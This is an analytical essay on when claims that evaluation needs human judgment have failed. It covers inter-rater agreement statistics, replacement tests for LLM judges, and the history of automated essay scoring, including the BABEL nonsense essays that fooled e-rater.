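# Claims that an evaluation task needs human judgment, and how long they have held

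## What the claims say and how to tell when one has failed

Social scientists long treated interpreting political messages as work for people, because it requires background knowledge and guessing the author's intent. In April 2023, Törnberg, in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, asked GPT-4 to name the party behind each of 500 tweets by American politicians. The model was more accurate than two political scientists and than the combined answer of ten paid online workers per tweet.

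Experts have said that human judgment is needed to grade essays, assess translations and summaries, recognise hateful speech and mark professional work. In each case, a program eventually took on some of the judging. An automated rater is any program that scores or labels work a person would otherwise judge. Early ones counted words. Many current ones are LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, given an item and written instructions for judging it. This history is useful now because developers and governments have to decide who will judge whether AI systems are safe, and some of them want to keep people in that job because they say it needs human judgment.

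### Four things the sentence can mean

People who say "This needs human judgment" may hold any of four different views, and evidence against one may not count against the other three.

The simplest claim, the matching claim, is that machines cannot produce the ratings that people produce. Anyone can test this prediction by collecting ratings from people and from a machine, and it fails if the ratings match.

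The understanding claim is that the machine does not grasp what it rates, even though its ratings may match. Törnberg quotes the social theorist Andrew Sayer's view that "meaning has to be understood, it cannot be measured or counted". Törnberg did ask GPT-4 to explain some answers. One tweet praised "a friend, a neighbor, a mom" who might soon join the highest court; GPT-4 answered Republican and pointed to the nomination of Amy Coney Barrett. Törnberg found the explanation plausible but added that nobody knows what process produced the answer. Someone who holds the understanding claim can therefore accept every figure in the study. But if they predict that the lack of understanding will lead to bad ratings on some kind of item, they are making a matching claim, which a test can settle.

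The answerability claim is that a person must be responsible for the evaluation. A student who fails an examination may want a named examiner who can explain the mark, hear an appeal and lose the job for careless marking. A machine could not fill that role even if its ratings were perfect. An institution can drop the requirement, but that is a policy decision, and no measurement forces the institution to make it.

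The last claim, the reaction claim, is that the human response is itself the thing being measured. If a company wants to know which of two synthetic voices listeners prefer, the listeners' preference is the answer. A machine can predict it, perhaps very well, but only new listeners can show that the prediction still holds. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, similarly distinguish studies that need one label per item from studies of how people disagree. For the second kind, they propose checking the machine separately within each demographic group, or rejecting any machine that makes a panel of raters agree noticeably more than people do. In their simulations, the latter rule reduces the share of genuinely better raters that pass from 98% to 3% at the same tolerance. The rule therefore suits studies that aim to preserve human variety, but is a very poor choice when the aim is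 accurate labels.

Agreement data can refute only the matching claim. People rarely say which claim they are making, so it helps to identify the claim before concluding that it has failed.

### Agreement, and why raw percentages flatter

The usual standard for testing the matching claim is human-human agreement, meaning how often independent people give the same item the same rating, or how close their ratings are. It would be odd to expect a machine to agree with people more than they agree with one another.

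Percentages alone mislead, though. Suppose two moderators read the same 100 comments and each flags ten as abusive. They have five of those in common. Each also flags five that the other let through, and both let the remaining 85 through. They agree on 90 comments out of 100, which sounds excellent. But two moderators who flagged ten comments each at random would still agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Chance-corrected agreement takes away that free credit:

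(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random rating would produce. The lower figure describes the two moderators better, because when one flags a comment, the other agrees only half the time. If each had flagged half of the comments, the same 90% agreement would have given 0.80.

Cohen's kappa is this formula applied to two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement, which gives the same result in the example (1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.18). Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count a disagreement between one star and five as worse than one between four and five.

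Correcting for chance lowers agreement scores considerably on real data. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which sorts chatbots' replies to users who contradict them, two expert annotators agreed on 77.5% of labels, but their kappa was 0.58. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language researchers report their use of human raters, had 79.2% agreement and an alpha of 0.585. These values are ordinary for careful people on a fiddly task, and they are the standard for judging an LLM on the same task. On the hardest of the four layers of labels in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, agreement was 0.52 between the LLM judge and a person, and 0.54 between the two people. The low agreement there is probably due more to the categories than to the judge.

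Sometimes the human standard that a machine has to match is very low. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) examined evaluative language, the wording by which writers convey approval or disapproval, and concluded that agreement was too low to trust either the human or the machine labels as training data. All of its human annotators were non-native speakers of English, which may partly explain the low agreement. A machine that equals people on such a task refutes the claim that machines cannot match them, but this shows little, because the people have not shown that they can do the task either.

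Comparisons are also unreliable when the two agreement figures come from different items. *Auto-Features* (2026), a project that labels car features in sales adverts, measured a kappa of 0.682 between its LLM and people and 0.641 between people. The LLM redid all 1,301 tasks, but only 108 had been done by two people, so the human figure comes from those 108. If they were harder than the rest, the LLM's higher score might be due to easier tasks. The paper sensibly claims only that the LLM is as reliable as one more human annotator.

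### Gold labels and their faults

Researchers often compare each rater with a gold label, the rating they treat as correct, rather than with other raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, say that gold labels come from a rigorous process such as expert consensus or heavy quality control. They add that most projects lack the resources for this and use the collective answer of several annotators instead.

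Comparing a machine's agreement with gold labels to two people's agreement with each other unfairly favors the machine. Suppose two people each label 90% of yes-or-no items correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other on 82% of items (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). An equally accurate machine will agree with the correct labels on 90%, so it will look better than the people even though it is no more accurate.

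*Who Annotates in NLP?* has a similar problem. The best model it tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the adjudicated labels 79.9% of the time, while people agreed with each other 79.2% of the time. The 0.7-point lead means very little because the two figures measure different kinds of agreement. The researchers seem to have noticed this, because they also compared the model with individual people's labels from before adjudication.

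The labels can also be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) took two collections of news summaries, labeled for whether each summary contained anything the article did not support, and had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash label them again. Two of the paper's authors then re-examined disputed cases. Of the 100 they examined in the larger collection, the two models agreed against the official label in 63, and the adjudicators sided with the models in 55 of those, or 87%. In the smaller collection the figure was 71%. The adjudicators could read each model's stated reasons before deciding, which may have persuaded them in some cases. Even a much lower figure would mean that some of the errors counted against a judge are mistakes in the labels.

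*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) is unusually open about what its accuracy figures measure. Unless marked otherwise, "accuracy" in its tables means agreement with the supplied labels. When a person re-checked items where the judges or the labels were in dispute, the comparison between the paper's judging system and OpenAI's GPT-6 shifted in GPT-6's favour by 1.7 points on one task and 3.3 on another. Of the 183 final human labels, 36 were indecisive.

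### Why agreement cannot show that a machine is better

Suppose a person is right 90% of the time. A machine that is always right will agree with that person on 90% of items, while a machine that copies the person, including their mistakes, will agree on all of them. So past a certain point, higher agreement may mean better judgment or shared mistakes, and you can't tell which from the agreement figure.

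Calderon and colleagues prove a version of this for their own measure. The ideal machine, which gets a perfect score, always predicts the annotators' majority vote (or, for numerical ratings, their average), so a machine loses points when it is right and the majority is wrong.

Showing that a machine is better than people requires correct answers that do not come from the raters. Törnberg had them because politicians' party affiliations are public knowledge. Examinations with fixed answers and completed experiments also provide them. Calderon and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models predicted the outcomes of neuroscience experiments with 81.4% accuracy, against 63.4% for human experts. There are no comparable answers for the quality of an essay or the adequacy of a translation, so the strongest conclusion available on those tasks is usually that the machine matches people.

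### Three dates for one claim

A matching date is the date of the first published result in which an automated rater does as well as human raters of a stated kind on a stated test. The kind of human rater matters a great deal, as do the other qualifications in this definition.

Crowd raters are paid laypeople recruited online, and expert raters are trained professionals in the field. In March 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the same written instructions for labelling tweets, with three trained political science students as a separate group. This gives a date when a model matched crowd raters on one family of tasks. Törnberg's comparison with experts followed within weeks, so for reading tweets, the dates for matching crowd and expert raters look almost identical.

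Törnberg's two experts were political scientists who did not specialise in American politics, and the pooled crowd beat them. April 2023 is therefore the date a machine matched experts only in a fairly loose sense of "expert". "Crowd" is just as loose a term. In a pilot without strict screening, Törnberg's crowd workers did no better than chance, so a machine could have matched them by guessing. Getting useful answers required specially qualified workers, control questions and the rejection of bad batches.

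Whether a claim has failed depends just as much on the stated test. Calderon and colleagues found that, on photographs of skin lesions, all the models they tried could stand in for trained students on questions about colour, such as a bluish glow. The models struggled with questions about shape, such as an irregular border. A claim that only people could assess these photographs would have been wrong about colour but not about shape, and a single date for its failure would hide that difference.

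The adoption date is the date from which an automated rater's verdicts decide real cases without a person rating each one. Neither study of tweets has one, because the model's answers did not decide anyone's grade, account or job. Adoption does not have to follow matching. An institution under pressure to cut costs can adopt a rater that is worse than its staff, and one that cares about accountability can keep paying people to rate long after a machine has matched them.

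### The alternative annotator test

None of this defines "does as well as". Researchers used to report an accuracy or a correlation without saying whether a value such as 0.6 was good enough. In January 2025 Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test, a statistical test of whether an automated rater can replace a human one without lowering the quality of the ratings. It needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, between 50 and 100 items.

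In an invented example, three trained students, Ada, Ben and Cleo, each label the same 100 items, and so does a machine. The test first leaves Ada out. For each item, it compares the share of the remaining students whose label matches the machine's with the share whose label matches Ada's. (For numerical ratings, it uses distance from the other students' scores instead.) The machine earns a point if its share is at least as high as Ada's, and Ada earns a point if hers is at least as high as the machine's, so both earn a point when they tie.

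Suppose Ada and the machine tie on 76 of 100 items, Ada comes closer on 14, and the machine comes closer on 10. The machine's advantage probability, the proportion of items on which it does at least as well as Ada, is 0.86, and Ada's is 0.90.

Ada is ahead, so without an adjustment the machine would fail. The test subtracts a cost margin from her figure because the machine is far cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Ada counts as skilled, which lowers her figure to 0.75. A paired t-test then checks whether the machine's 0.86 beats 0.75 by more than luck would explain. Here the probability of a gap this large by luck alone (the p-value) is about 0.014.

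The same comparison follows with Ben left out and then with Cleo left out. Suppose the p-values are 0.004 for Ben and 0.20 for Cleo. Running three tests makes a win by chance more likely, and the tests overlap because each student is also part of the standard for judging the other two. A standard correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, therefore ranks the p-values and applies stricter limits, which for three annotators are roughly 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 instead of 0.05 for each. Ben's and Ada's results remain significant and Cleo's does not. The machine has beaten two of the three people, so it passes with a winning rate of 0.67 against a pass mark of 0.5.

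Counting how many people a machine beats has one clear advantage over comparing it with their average, which a single low score can pull down. Calderon and colleagues imagine an exam on which a machine scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The machine beats the human average of 60 but scores lower than two of the three people.

The cost margin deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It is largest when the machine is compared with experts, so the machine gets a bigger allowance when the humans are better. The size of the margin also strongly affects the results. In the paper's own analysis, nearly every model passed nearly everywhere once the margin exceeded 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A pass therefore means that the machine is good enough to be worth the savings, which is useful for a researcher on a budget to know but is a weaker result than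 "as good as an expert". The paper itself sets the margin to zero for studies of whether machines outperform people on questions with known answers.

The test covered six models of the GPT-4o generation and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot conversations.

Careless or cynical users can pass the test too easily. They can recruit weak annotators, which is why Calderon and colleagues want human-human agreement reported alongside every result. They can also use a lopsided set of labels. If nearly nine in ten items carry the same label, a program that always gives that label gets enough ties to pass. The paper offers a reweighting for such cases.

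Other researchers soon adopted the test, often near its minimum size. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a paper on how language models work internally, used it to justify two LLM judges, comparing them with three graduate students on 50 items per task with a margin of 0.15. One judge won against all three students and the other against two. With three annotators, the winning rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so one person's labels can decide whether a judge passes.

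A more serious limit is that the test needs the same people to rate many of the same items. Crowdsourced ratings often come from many people who each rate only a few. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs each, which is far too few to test each annotator separately, and the paper set the winning rate aside as uninformative.

### The AltRA-Test

In November 2026 Omar and colleagues, who include the earlier test's three authors, published the AltRA-Test, a version without that requirement. It ignores who gave which label and treats each item's human ratings as a pool. It needs at least three ratings per item.

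The procedure draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each item to form an all-human panel. It then forms a mixed panel by replacing one randomly chosen label per item with the machine's label. The gap is Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel minus alpha for the all-human panel. A positive gap means that agreement is higher in the mixed panel.

As before, the machine gets some slack, but here the amount depends on how much people disagree. For panels of three the default margin is

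0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

so the machine may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. (Larger panels get a smaller margin, since one replaced label out of ten moves the total less than one out of three.) The computer repeats the whole draw, 300 times in the paper's main experiments, and adds the margin to the gap each time. The machine passes if the result is above zero even at the fifth percentile, meaning in all but the worst 5% of draws.

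Two of the paper's datasets show the range of outcomes. In CEBaB, crowd workers read restaurant reviews and identified the star rating, from one to five. In Loneliness, three annotators each rated the intensity of loneliness in every item, also on five levels.

| | CEBaB | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Margin | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Level the mixed panel has to beat | 0.692 | 0.890 |
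| Best mixed panel in the main results | 0.79 | 0.61 |

On CEBaB, the mixed panel's score had to stay above 0.692, and it rose to 0.79. All eleven text models passed, including one with only three billion parameters. On Loneliness, the best model fell short of passing by 0.28.

The mixed figures understate how far apart the two cases are, because a panel of three still contains one pair of humans. If the machine uses each label about as often as people do, the mixed figure is the average of that human pair and the two human-machine pairs. Solving for the human-machine pairs under that assumption gives agreement of about 0.83 between the best models and a typical person on CEBaB, compared with 0.72 between people. On Loneliness, it gives about 0.47 for the best model, compared with 0.90 between people.

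Strong agreement among people therefore does not make a task easy for machines. Part of the Loneliness gap may come from how those three annotators used the scale. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the mixed-panel result from 0.32 to 0.59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and from 0.57 to 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both still failed by a wide margin.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, for 201 pairings of judge and dataset. With the default prompt, which has the model reason step by step, 71 pairings passed (35%). When each judge used the best of up to five prompting methods, 95 passed (47%). Choosing the best method after seeing the results slightly inflates the pass rate, so the rate for a researcher who picks one prompt in advance probably lies between the two.

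Neither percentage measures how well the best available AI performs, because 11 of the 18 models were small open-weight models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the list included no Claude model and nothing from the GPT-6 generation. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with its best prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, no more than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The dataset affected the results more than the model or the prompt did. With the default prompt, no judge passed on Loneliness, experts' ratings of photo captions, persuasiveness or the severity of hate speech.

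There is decent evidence that passing the test reflects real quality. In simulations with 200 items and known right answers, the test accepted 98% of machines that were more accurate than the simulated people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. One real dataset, CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs, also has independent correct labels. People labeled 94% of the photographs correctly on average. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that did at least as well as people, and none of the 36 that did worse.

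According to the paper, shared mistakes are still a problem. When the simulated people had a common bias that the machine lacked, the pass rate for better machines dropped to 91%, because some failed for disagreeing with the people.

The date when machines are said to have matched people can also depend on the test used. On the nine datasets where both replacement tests could run, their results agreed in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset of irony, nine models passed the AltRA-Test, but none passed the alternative annotator test with its margin at 0.1. Without an answer key, nobody can say which result was right, so a claim that machines have "matched people" at irony ought to name the test.

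Omar and colleagues warn about tasks on which people barely agree. The margin grows as human agreement falls, until even random labels can pass. In their simulations, a machine that assigned labels at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when agreement was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

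Five of their 20 datasets fall short of that. All five cover which image, web page, voice or video people prefer, or how good synthetic speech sounds. Agreement on one of the voice datasets was 0.01. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on at least four of the five, which is not impressive. Without these datasets, its score changes from 16 out of 20 to 11 or 12 out of 15.

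## Grading essays

Ellis Page taught high school English in the early 1950s and spent his weekends marking essays. In December 1964, by then a researcher at the University of Connecticut, he began Project Essay Grade (PEG), the first program to grade them. He described it in a 1966 article, *The Imminence of Grading Essays by Computer*. Commercial use did not begin until 1999, later than the title suggested, but Page already had decent evidence in 1966 that a computer could grade about as well as a teacher.

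### What Page's program counted

PEG graded essays using features that a 1960s computer could count, without interpreting the text. Page called these features "proxes" (from "approximation"). One was the number of words not on a list of common words. Proxes stood in for "trins" (from "intrinsic"), the qualities a teacher cares about, such as apt choice of words.

In 1967, Page described the first trial in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. At least four teachers independently graded each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12 of an American high school. Typists copied the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 features of each one, including the number of commas, dashes, prepositions and spelling errors and whether it had a title. Multiple regression then weighted the 30 features so that their sum came as close as possible to the teachers'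 grades.

Essay length had the largest weight, 0.32, so an essay one standard deviation longer than average, and average in every other respect, got a grade 0.32 standard deviations higher. Variation in word length had a weight of 0.30, and spelling errors had a weight of −0.13. Average word length was one of the best single predictors of the teachers' grades, with a correlation of 0.51, but its weight was only 0.12. This is presumably because pupils who use long words also vary their word length more, and the regression counts that overlap only once.

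The weighted sum had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' grades. That figure overstates the program's accuracy because Page had set the weights using those same essays, so he ran a stricter test. He set the weights on one batch of essays and had the computer grade 138 essays by other students. He published the correlations between five judges, labelled A to E, under the heading "Which One is the Computer?", first in 1966 and again in 1967. In the 1967 paper, he wrote that for practical purposes nobody could tell the judges apart.

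The computer was judge C, as Page revealed decades later in a chapter of Shermis and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring* (2003). Knowing this, anyone can redo the comparison. The computer's correlation with the teachers averaged 0.50, and the teachers' correlation with one another averaged 0.55. The computer ranked last of the five judges, but teacher A was barely higher at 0.51, and with 138 essays a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

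The same table makes the 0.71 easier to interpret. The average of four teachers' grades is steadier than one teacher's grade, so it is easier to predict. On the new essays, the computer's correlation with that average works out at roughly 0.62. A fifth teacher similar to the other four would have had a correlation of about 0.67.

Some critics told Page that a machine might grade mechanics but would fail on originality. In 1966 he had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same 30 computer-measured text features ("proxes") predicted the ratings for creativity slightly better than those for mechanics (0.66 against 0.64, after an adjustment for the number of features). The teachers were less consistent about creativity than about any other trait. When Page corrected for that, the gap widened to 0.78 for creativity against 0.69 for mechanics.

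The program predicted teachers' ratings for "creativity", which is enough to count against the matching claim but is poor evidence that the program could recognise a creative essay. Commas and word lengths are unlikely to reveal originality. Page offered a more likely explanation in 2003, which is that many judges who rate separate traits mostly repeat their overall opinion of the essay.

### The blind test of 1995

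Page shelved the project for most of the 1970s and early 1980s because students wrote by hand and very few had access to a computer. When he revived it, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs many American admission and licensing tests, arranged a blind trial on essays by people applying to become teachers. *Making the Grade* (Viadero, 1995) reports that Page's team used 1,014 graded essays to tune the program. Another 300 essays each had six human ratings, which ETS kept from the team until the end.

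PEG's correlation with the average of the six ratings was about 0.88. Its correlation with a single rater averaged 0.74, clearly higher than the average of about 0.65 between two raters. The single-rater figures are more useful for comparing PEG with human raters because both measure agreement with one rater on the same essays.

A program that counts features of an essay can outperform human raters because individual raters are inconsistent. They get tired, their tastes differ, and some are generous. PEG's weights come from many people's ratings, which averages out most of this inconsistency, and it applies the same weights to every essay. If each human rating is the essay's true grade plus that rater's own error, the correlations imply that a single rater's correlation with the true grade was about 0.8 and PEG's was about 0.9. But the "true" grade here is only what the raters have in common,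 including any shared preference for long essays.

During a trial at a Connecticut high school, a student named Nicolas Wright got a high score from the computer for an essay arguing that an outdoor recreation club would be too dangerous because of rabid aardvarks and tsunamis in the swimming pools. Page thought few students would risk such an essay on a real test, but he still recommended that, for the time being, at least one person look at every essay the computer graded.

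By 2003 Page had been hearing objections for almost forty years. Some critics told him that a computer cannot understand or appreciate an essay, and therefore cannot measure what a human judge measures. Page answered with a variant of the Turing test. He imagined six human raters and the computer program PEG behind seven doors, with 300 essays passed under each. He wrote that an observer could easily identify the computer because its scores would agree best with the others.

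Other critics objected that PEG counted the wrong things. Page replied that testing programs assess their human raters in the same way, by dropping those whose scores correlate poorly with everyone else's. He admitted that the dropped rater might be the only one who was really qualified. This seems to concede more than he intended, because it means that human and computer graders only have to agree with the group, not show that they can recognise good writing.

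### From one vendor to nine

In 1999 ETS began using its own program, e-rater, to score essays in the Graduate Management Admission Test, the entrance exam for business schools. A person still graded every essay. E-rater replaced the second human grader, and another person graded the essay when the two scores were more than a point apart.

E-rater had more sophisticated features than PEG but used the same method. People grade a large sample of essays, the program measures features of each, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the human grades. Les Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became the best-known critic of these programs, explains some of the features in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020). E-rater estimates the sophistication of vocabulary from how rare and long the words are. It measures organisation and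 development by the number of sections and their average length.

It also looks for grammatical errors, with uneven success. According to research Perelman cites, the classroom version found only about 25% of preposition errors and about 40% of article errors ("a" and "the"), while programs of this type are much better at catching wrong verb forms.

People in the field soon regarded the question of whether programs could match human raters as settled. In his foreword to Shermis and Burstein's book, the education researcher Carl Bereiter wrote that there seemed to be "no new worlds to conquer as far as matching the human rater is concerned". But even enthusiasts like Shermis and Burstein thought that some writing, such as poetry, might always be difficult to evaluate. In January 1999 the developers of a rival program had told The Christian Science Monitor that their program could not grade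 creative writing (*Essays get the electronic red pen*).

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation funded the largest public comparison, in 2012. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner collected 22,029 essays that students in six American states had written in response to eight questions. Nine developers tuned their programs on essays with known human scores, then predicted the scores of 4,343 others. Of the five measures of agreement the study reported, its team later relied on quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

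Shermis and Hamner concluded that, overall, the programs could produce scores similar to human scores. Education Week (2012) reported that the two sets of scores largely "matched up", and a university press release made the stronger claim of "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

Perelman disputes nearly all of this in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), a reprint of a reply he wrote in 2013. He points out that many of the "essays" were single paragraphs. The average length was between 99 and 173 words in five of the eight sets. Four sets tested only whether students had understood a text. One asked what obstacles the builders of the Empire State Building faced in trying to let airships dock there, and the graders had a list of acceptable answers. Perelman thought he could write a program to grade those answers by counting key phrases, though he had last taken a programming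 class in 1967.

His most serious complaint is that the study measured the human readers and the programs against different standards. It compared the two readers with each other, but it compared the programs with a final score calculated from the readers' scores. In four sets, the final score was the higher of the readers' two scores whenever they differed. A program could learn to round up, while the readers did not know that rounding up would help.

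In three other sets, the final score was essentially the sum of the two readers' scores. This also favors the programs, because a sum is more reliable than either score alone, but here the advantage can be estimated. If a third reader agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other, that reader's correlation with the sum would be higher than the correlation between the first two. The programs should have had to match that higher correlation.

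| Essay set | Correlation between the two readers | Expected for a third reader against their sum | Median program against the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Perelman is right that the published comparison was unfair, but on these three sets the programs were still about as good as another reader. On set 1, the programs look much worse by exact agreement, but they had more possible scores to choose from. The readers, choosing from six scores, agreed exactly 64% of the time, while the best program matched the final score, a total between 2 and 12, 47% of the time.

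Set 2 is the exception, and it supports Perelman. The first reader's score was the final score, so the second reader and the programs were compared with the same score. It was also a conventional assignment, in which students were asked to argue a position. The second reader's correlation was 0.80 for content and style and 0.76 for grammar and spelling, compared with 0.71 and 0.67 for the median program. The second reader also matched the first reader exactly more often than any of the nine programs did, on both scores.

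Shermis and Hamner reported no tests of statistical significance, although nine programs, nine sets of scores (set 2 had two) and five measures gave 405 chances for a lucky result. Perelman notes that Shermis later told a reporter that major vendors had made leaving them out a condition of taking part. The 2012 study is reasonable evidence that programs matched trained readers on some school writing, but it is evidence that they did not on the one set where students had to make an argument and the comparison was direct.

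### What the teachers claimed in 2013

In early 2013 a group called Professionals Against Machine Scoring of Student Essays in High-Stakes Assessment started a petition. Paul Corrigan, who writes about college teaching, quoted its main demand that nobody use computer ratings of essays for "any decision affecting a person's life or livelihood". The petitioners called these ratings "reductive", "inaccurate" and "unfair". Nearly 2,000 educators had signed by the time HuffPost covered it.

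On April 15, 2013, the executive committee of the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE) approved a longer statement, *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*. It combines several claims people make when they say a task needs human judgment, and the evidence bears on them very differently.

NCTE's first argument is mainly a form of the matching claim. It wrote that computers "are unable to recognize or judge" logic, clarity, relevant ideas, quality of evidence, humor and other marks of good writing. This was a broadly fair description of how the programs worked in 2013, but it had been doubtful as a prediction about scores since 1966. Students who argue well also tend to write more and use a wider vocabulary, so a program can often give the right grade without assessing the argument. NCTE also claimed that programs get worse as essays get longer, and that students can trick them. Both are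 predictions about particular kinds of essay, and the claim about tricks has held up much better.

NCTE also argued that programs use "different, cruder methods" than people do. This is close to the claim about understanding, and agreement between program and human scores can't refute it.

NCTE makes a less familiar argument, that programs appear to equal people only because testing companies train people to score like programs, for example by telling them not to judge whether an essay's facts are correct. Bereiter, who was sympathetic to automated scoring, had made a similar observation about exams that test knowledge. He wrote that scorers under time pressure work through a checklist in a way "more appropriate for a machine than for a fatigue-prone human". If that is right, the programs matched scorers who were hurried, followed a scoring guide and didn't know the student. Nobody had tested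 the programs against a teacher who knows the student and has time to think.

NCTE makes the reaction claim at the end of its statement, where it says that people write to create "human interactions" and that machine scoring signals to students that their writing is not worth anyone's time to read. Dennis Baron, an English professor, had made a similar point to The Christian Science Monitor in 1999, saying that students want people to read what they write. More accurate programs would not resolve this objection. The petition comes closest to the answerability claim because it singles out decisions with serious consequences, but its stated reasons are mostly about accuracy and fairness.

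Several other arguments were about schools and did not depend on how well the programs graded. For example, districts without enough computers would be at a disadvantage. Sarah Freedman, who directed a writing research center at Berkeley, had pointed out to Viadero in 1995 that teachers learn a great deal by grading together and arguing about standards. Teachers would lose that even if a program graded perfectly.

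NCTE wrote in the present tense and did not predict what computers would never do. Chris Anson, who chaired the task force that prepared the statement, had gone further in 2006. His *Can't Touch This* argued that computers could not replicate the way people read and evaluate text, and would not until long after the current generation's writing had become archaic. One of his examples was "John wanted to marry his friend's wife. He bought some arsenic." Human readers infer the murder plot at once, but the programs Anson described needed every step spelled out.

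Current language models draw that inference easily, so if Anson meant that computers would be unable to follow ordinary prose, his forecast failed within a generation. He may instead have meant that they would not do it by the same mental process as people. That question is still open, but it has little to do with whether their grades are any good.

### Nonsense with high scores

Page had assumed that nearly everyone would write in good faith. In 2001, ETS reported on a trial in which it had invited writing specialists, linguists and software experts to write essays that would fool e-rater. According to NCTE's summary, human readers were within a point of each other on 92% of these essays, while e-rater was within a point of the readers on only 65%. E-rater was more likely to score too high than too low, and some writers got the top score by repeating whole paragraphs. The ETS researchers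 concluded that e-rater should not be used without human scorers.

In 2014 Perelman and three students built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which turns one to three keywords into a long, meaningless essay. They built it in four weeks, meeting once a week. One BABEL essay contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." On a practice site for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate school admissions test, e-rater gave that essay 6 out of 6.

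None of the 38 essays Perelman submitted scored below 4, and 16 got a 6. Length helped, since 14 of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit. BABEL could also get high scores from the three other scoring programs the team managed to test.

ETS researchers replied in 2018 that they had modified e-rater to flag BABEL's essays, which could then be sent to a person. Perelman wrote that ETS had solved a problem that does not exist, because no student can bring BABEL into an exam room. Students can, however, memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, which a detector for BABEL's output would probably miss. The revised e-rater also still gave many of the flagged essays good scores. In one set, which Perelman believes came from a test of English as a foreign language, nearly all of them got 5 out of 6.

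Both sides have a point. A bad score on a flagged essay does little harm if a person reads it. But the high scores show that e-rater's agreement with people depends on students not knowing, or not using, what it measures. Page's own answer to this in 1995 had been to keep the features secret. That is a weak defence for a test that thousands of people take and that coaching companies study for a living. (Developers who train AI models against an automated grader run into a similar problem.)

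ETS researchers found that, on one GRE essay task, e-rater scored test-takers from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. They suggested that coaching schools, which have students memorise long passages, might be responsible. A human rater notices that such a passage is slightly off topic, while e-rater scores it as fluent, well-organised prose. Perelman gives another possible cause, which is that e-rater misses many of the article errors common among native Mandarin speakers. E-rater also scored African American test-takers lower than human raters did, which Perelman connects to how well it detects non-standard verb forms.

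A grading program can be too generous to one group of writers and too harsh to another, yet still give the same average score as human graders. If those groups are small, checking whether the program agrees with people as often as people agree with each other may not reveal the problem either.

### Scoring without a second reader

An institution saves at most half of its grading costs if a person still reads every essay. The Texas Education Agency went further in spring 2024, when it began grading most written answers on its annual school tests by machine alone. The agency's program learned from about 3,000 answers that people had already graded. It scores every answer first, and people then regrade about a quarter of them, including those it scores with low confidence and those of a kind it does not recognise, such as answers with a lot of slang or in a language other than English. The agency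 expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year and to need fewer than 2,000 temporary graders instead of about 6,000.

Routing by confidence is a sensible way to use people, but it protects students only from errors that the program can detect. E-rater did not detect that BABEL's essays were nonsense. If a program scores a group of students wrongly with high confidence, it will not route their essays to a person, and only the human checks on other essays can reveal the mistake.

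A large language model can grade an essay using only the scoring guide, without a training sample. It responds to what the essay means, so it should not give high scores to BABEL's nonsense essays, but its scores may still differ from people's. In 2024, ETS researchers had GPT-4o grade about 13,000 essays by American school students without showing it any graded examples. On a six-point scale, its scores were about 0.9 points lower than those of human raters. For Asian American students, the gap was about 1.1 points.

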